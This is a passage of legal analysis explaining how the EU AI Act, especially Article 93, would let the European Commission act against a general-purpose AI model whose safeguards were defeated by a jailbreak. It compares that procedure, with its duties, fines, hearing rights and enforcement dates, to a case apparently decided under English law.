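The European Union's AI Act also lets a regulator act against a single model, but under duties that bind every comparable vendor. All developers of general-purpose models must document them. Those whose models pose a "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. If the same technique defeated two vendors' safeguards, the European Commission would judge both vendors under the same articles.

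The Commission can ask for documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. An official panel of scientists can prompt such a test by warning of a concrete risk. Under Article 93 the Commission may then ask the vendor to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the vendor and, if the vendor offers adequate commitments, make them binding and close the matter. A vendor that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

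The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the vendor at least ten working days to respond, though it can move faster in an emergency. The vendor can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. EU law, unlike English law, recognises equal treatment as a general principle, so the Commission must treat comparable cases alike unless it has an objective reason not to. But a company still cannot escape a valid order by showing that the regulator wrongly spared someone else, so the EU's courts would probably decide *Moog* in much the same way.

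Under this procedure, officials would have had to tell Anthropic what was wrong and hear its answer, and a fix like the new classifier could have become a binding commitment without a shutdown. The procedure is slower, which matters if the jailbreak really is dangerous. Article 93 also doesn't require the Commission to test rival models before it restricts one, so a slow or selective Commission could still leave a shared flaw unfixed in those models.

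The procedure is largely untested. The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, about a month after Fable 5 came back. Vendors have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, so for now two products with the same flaw may face different requirements because one is older.
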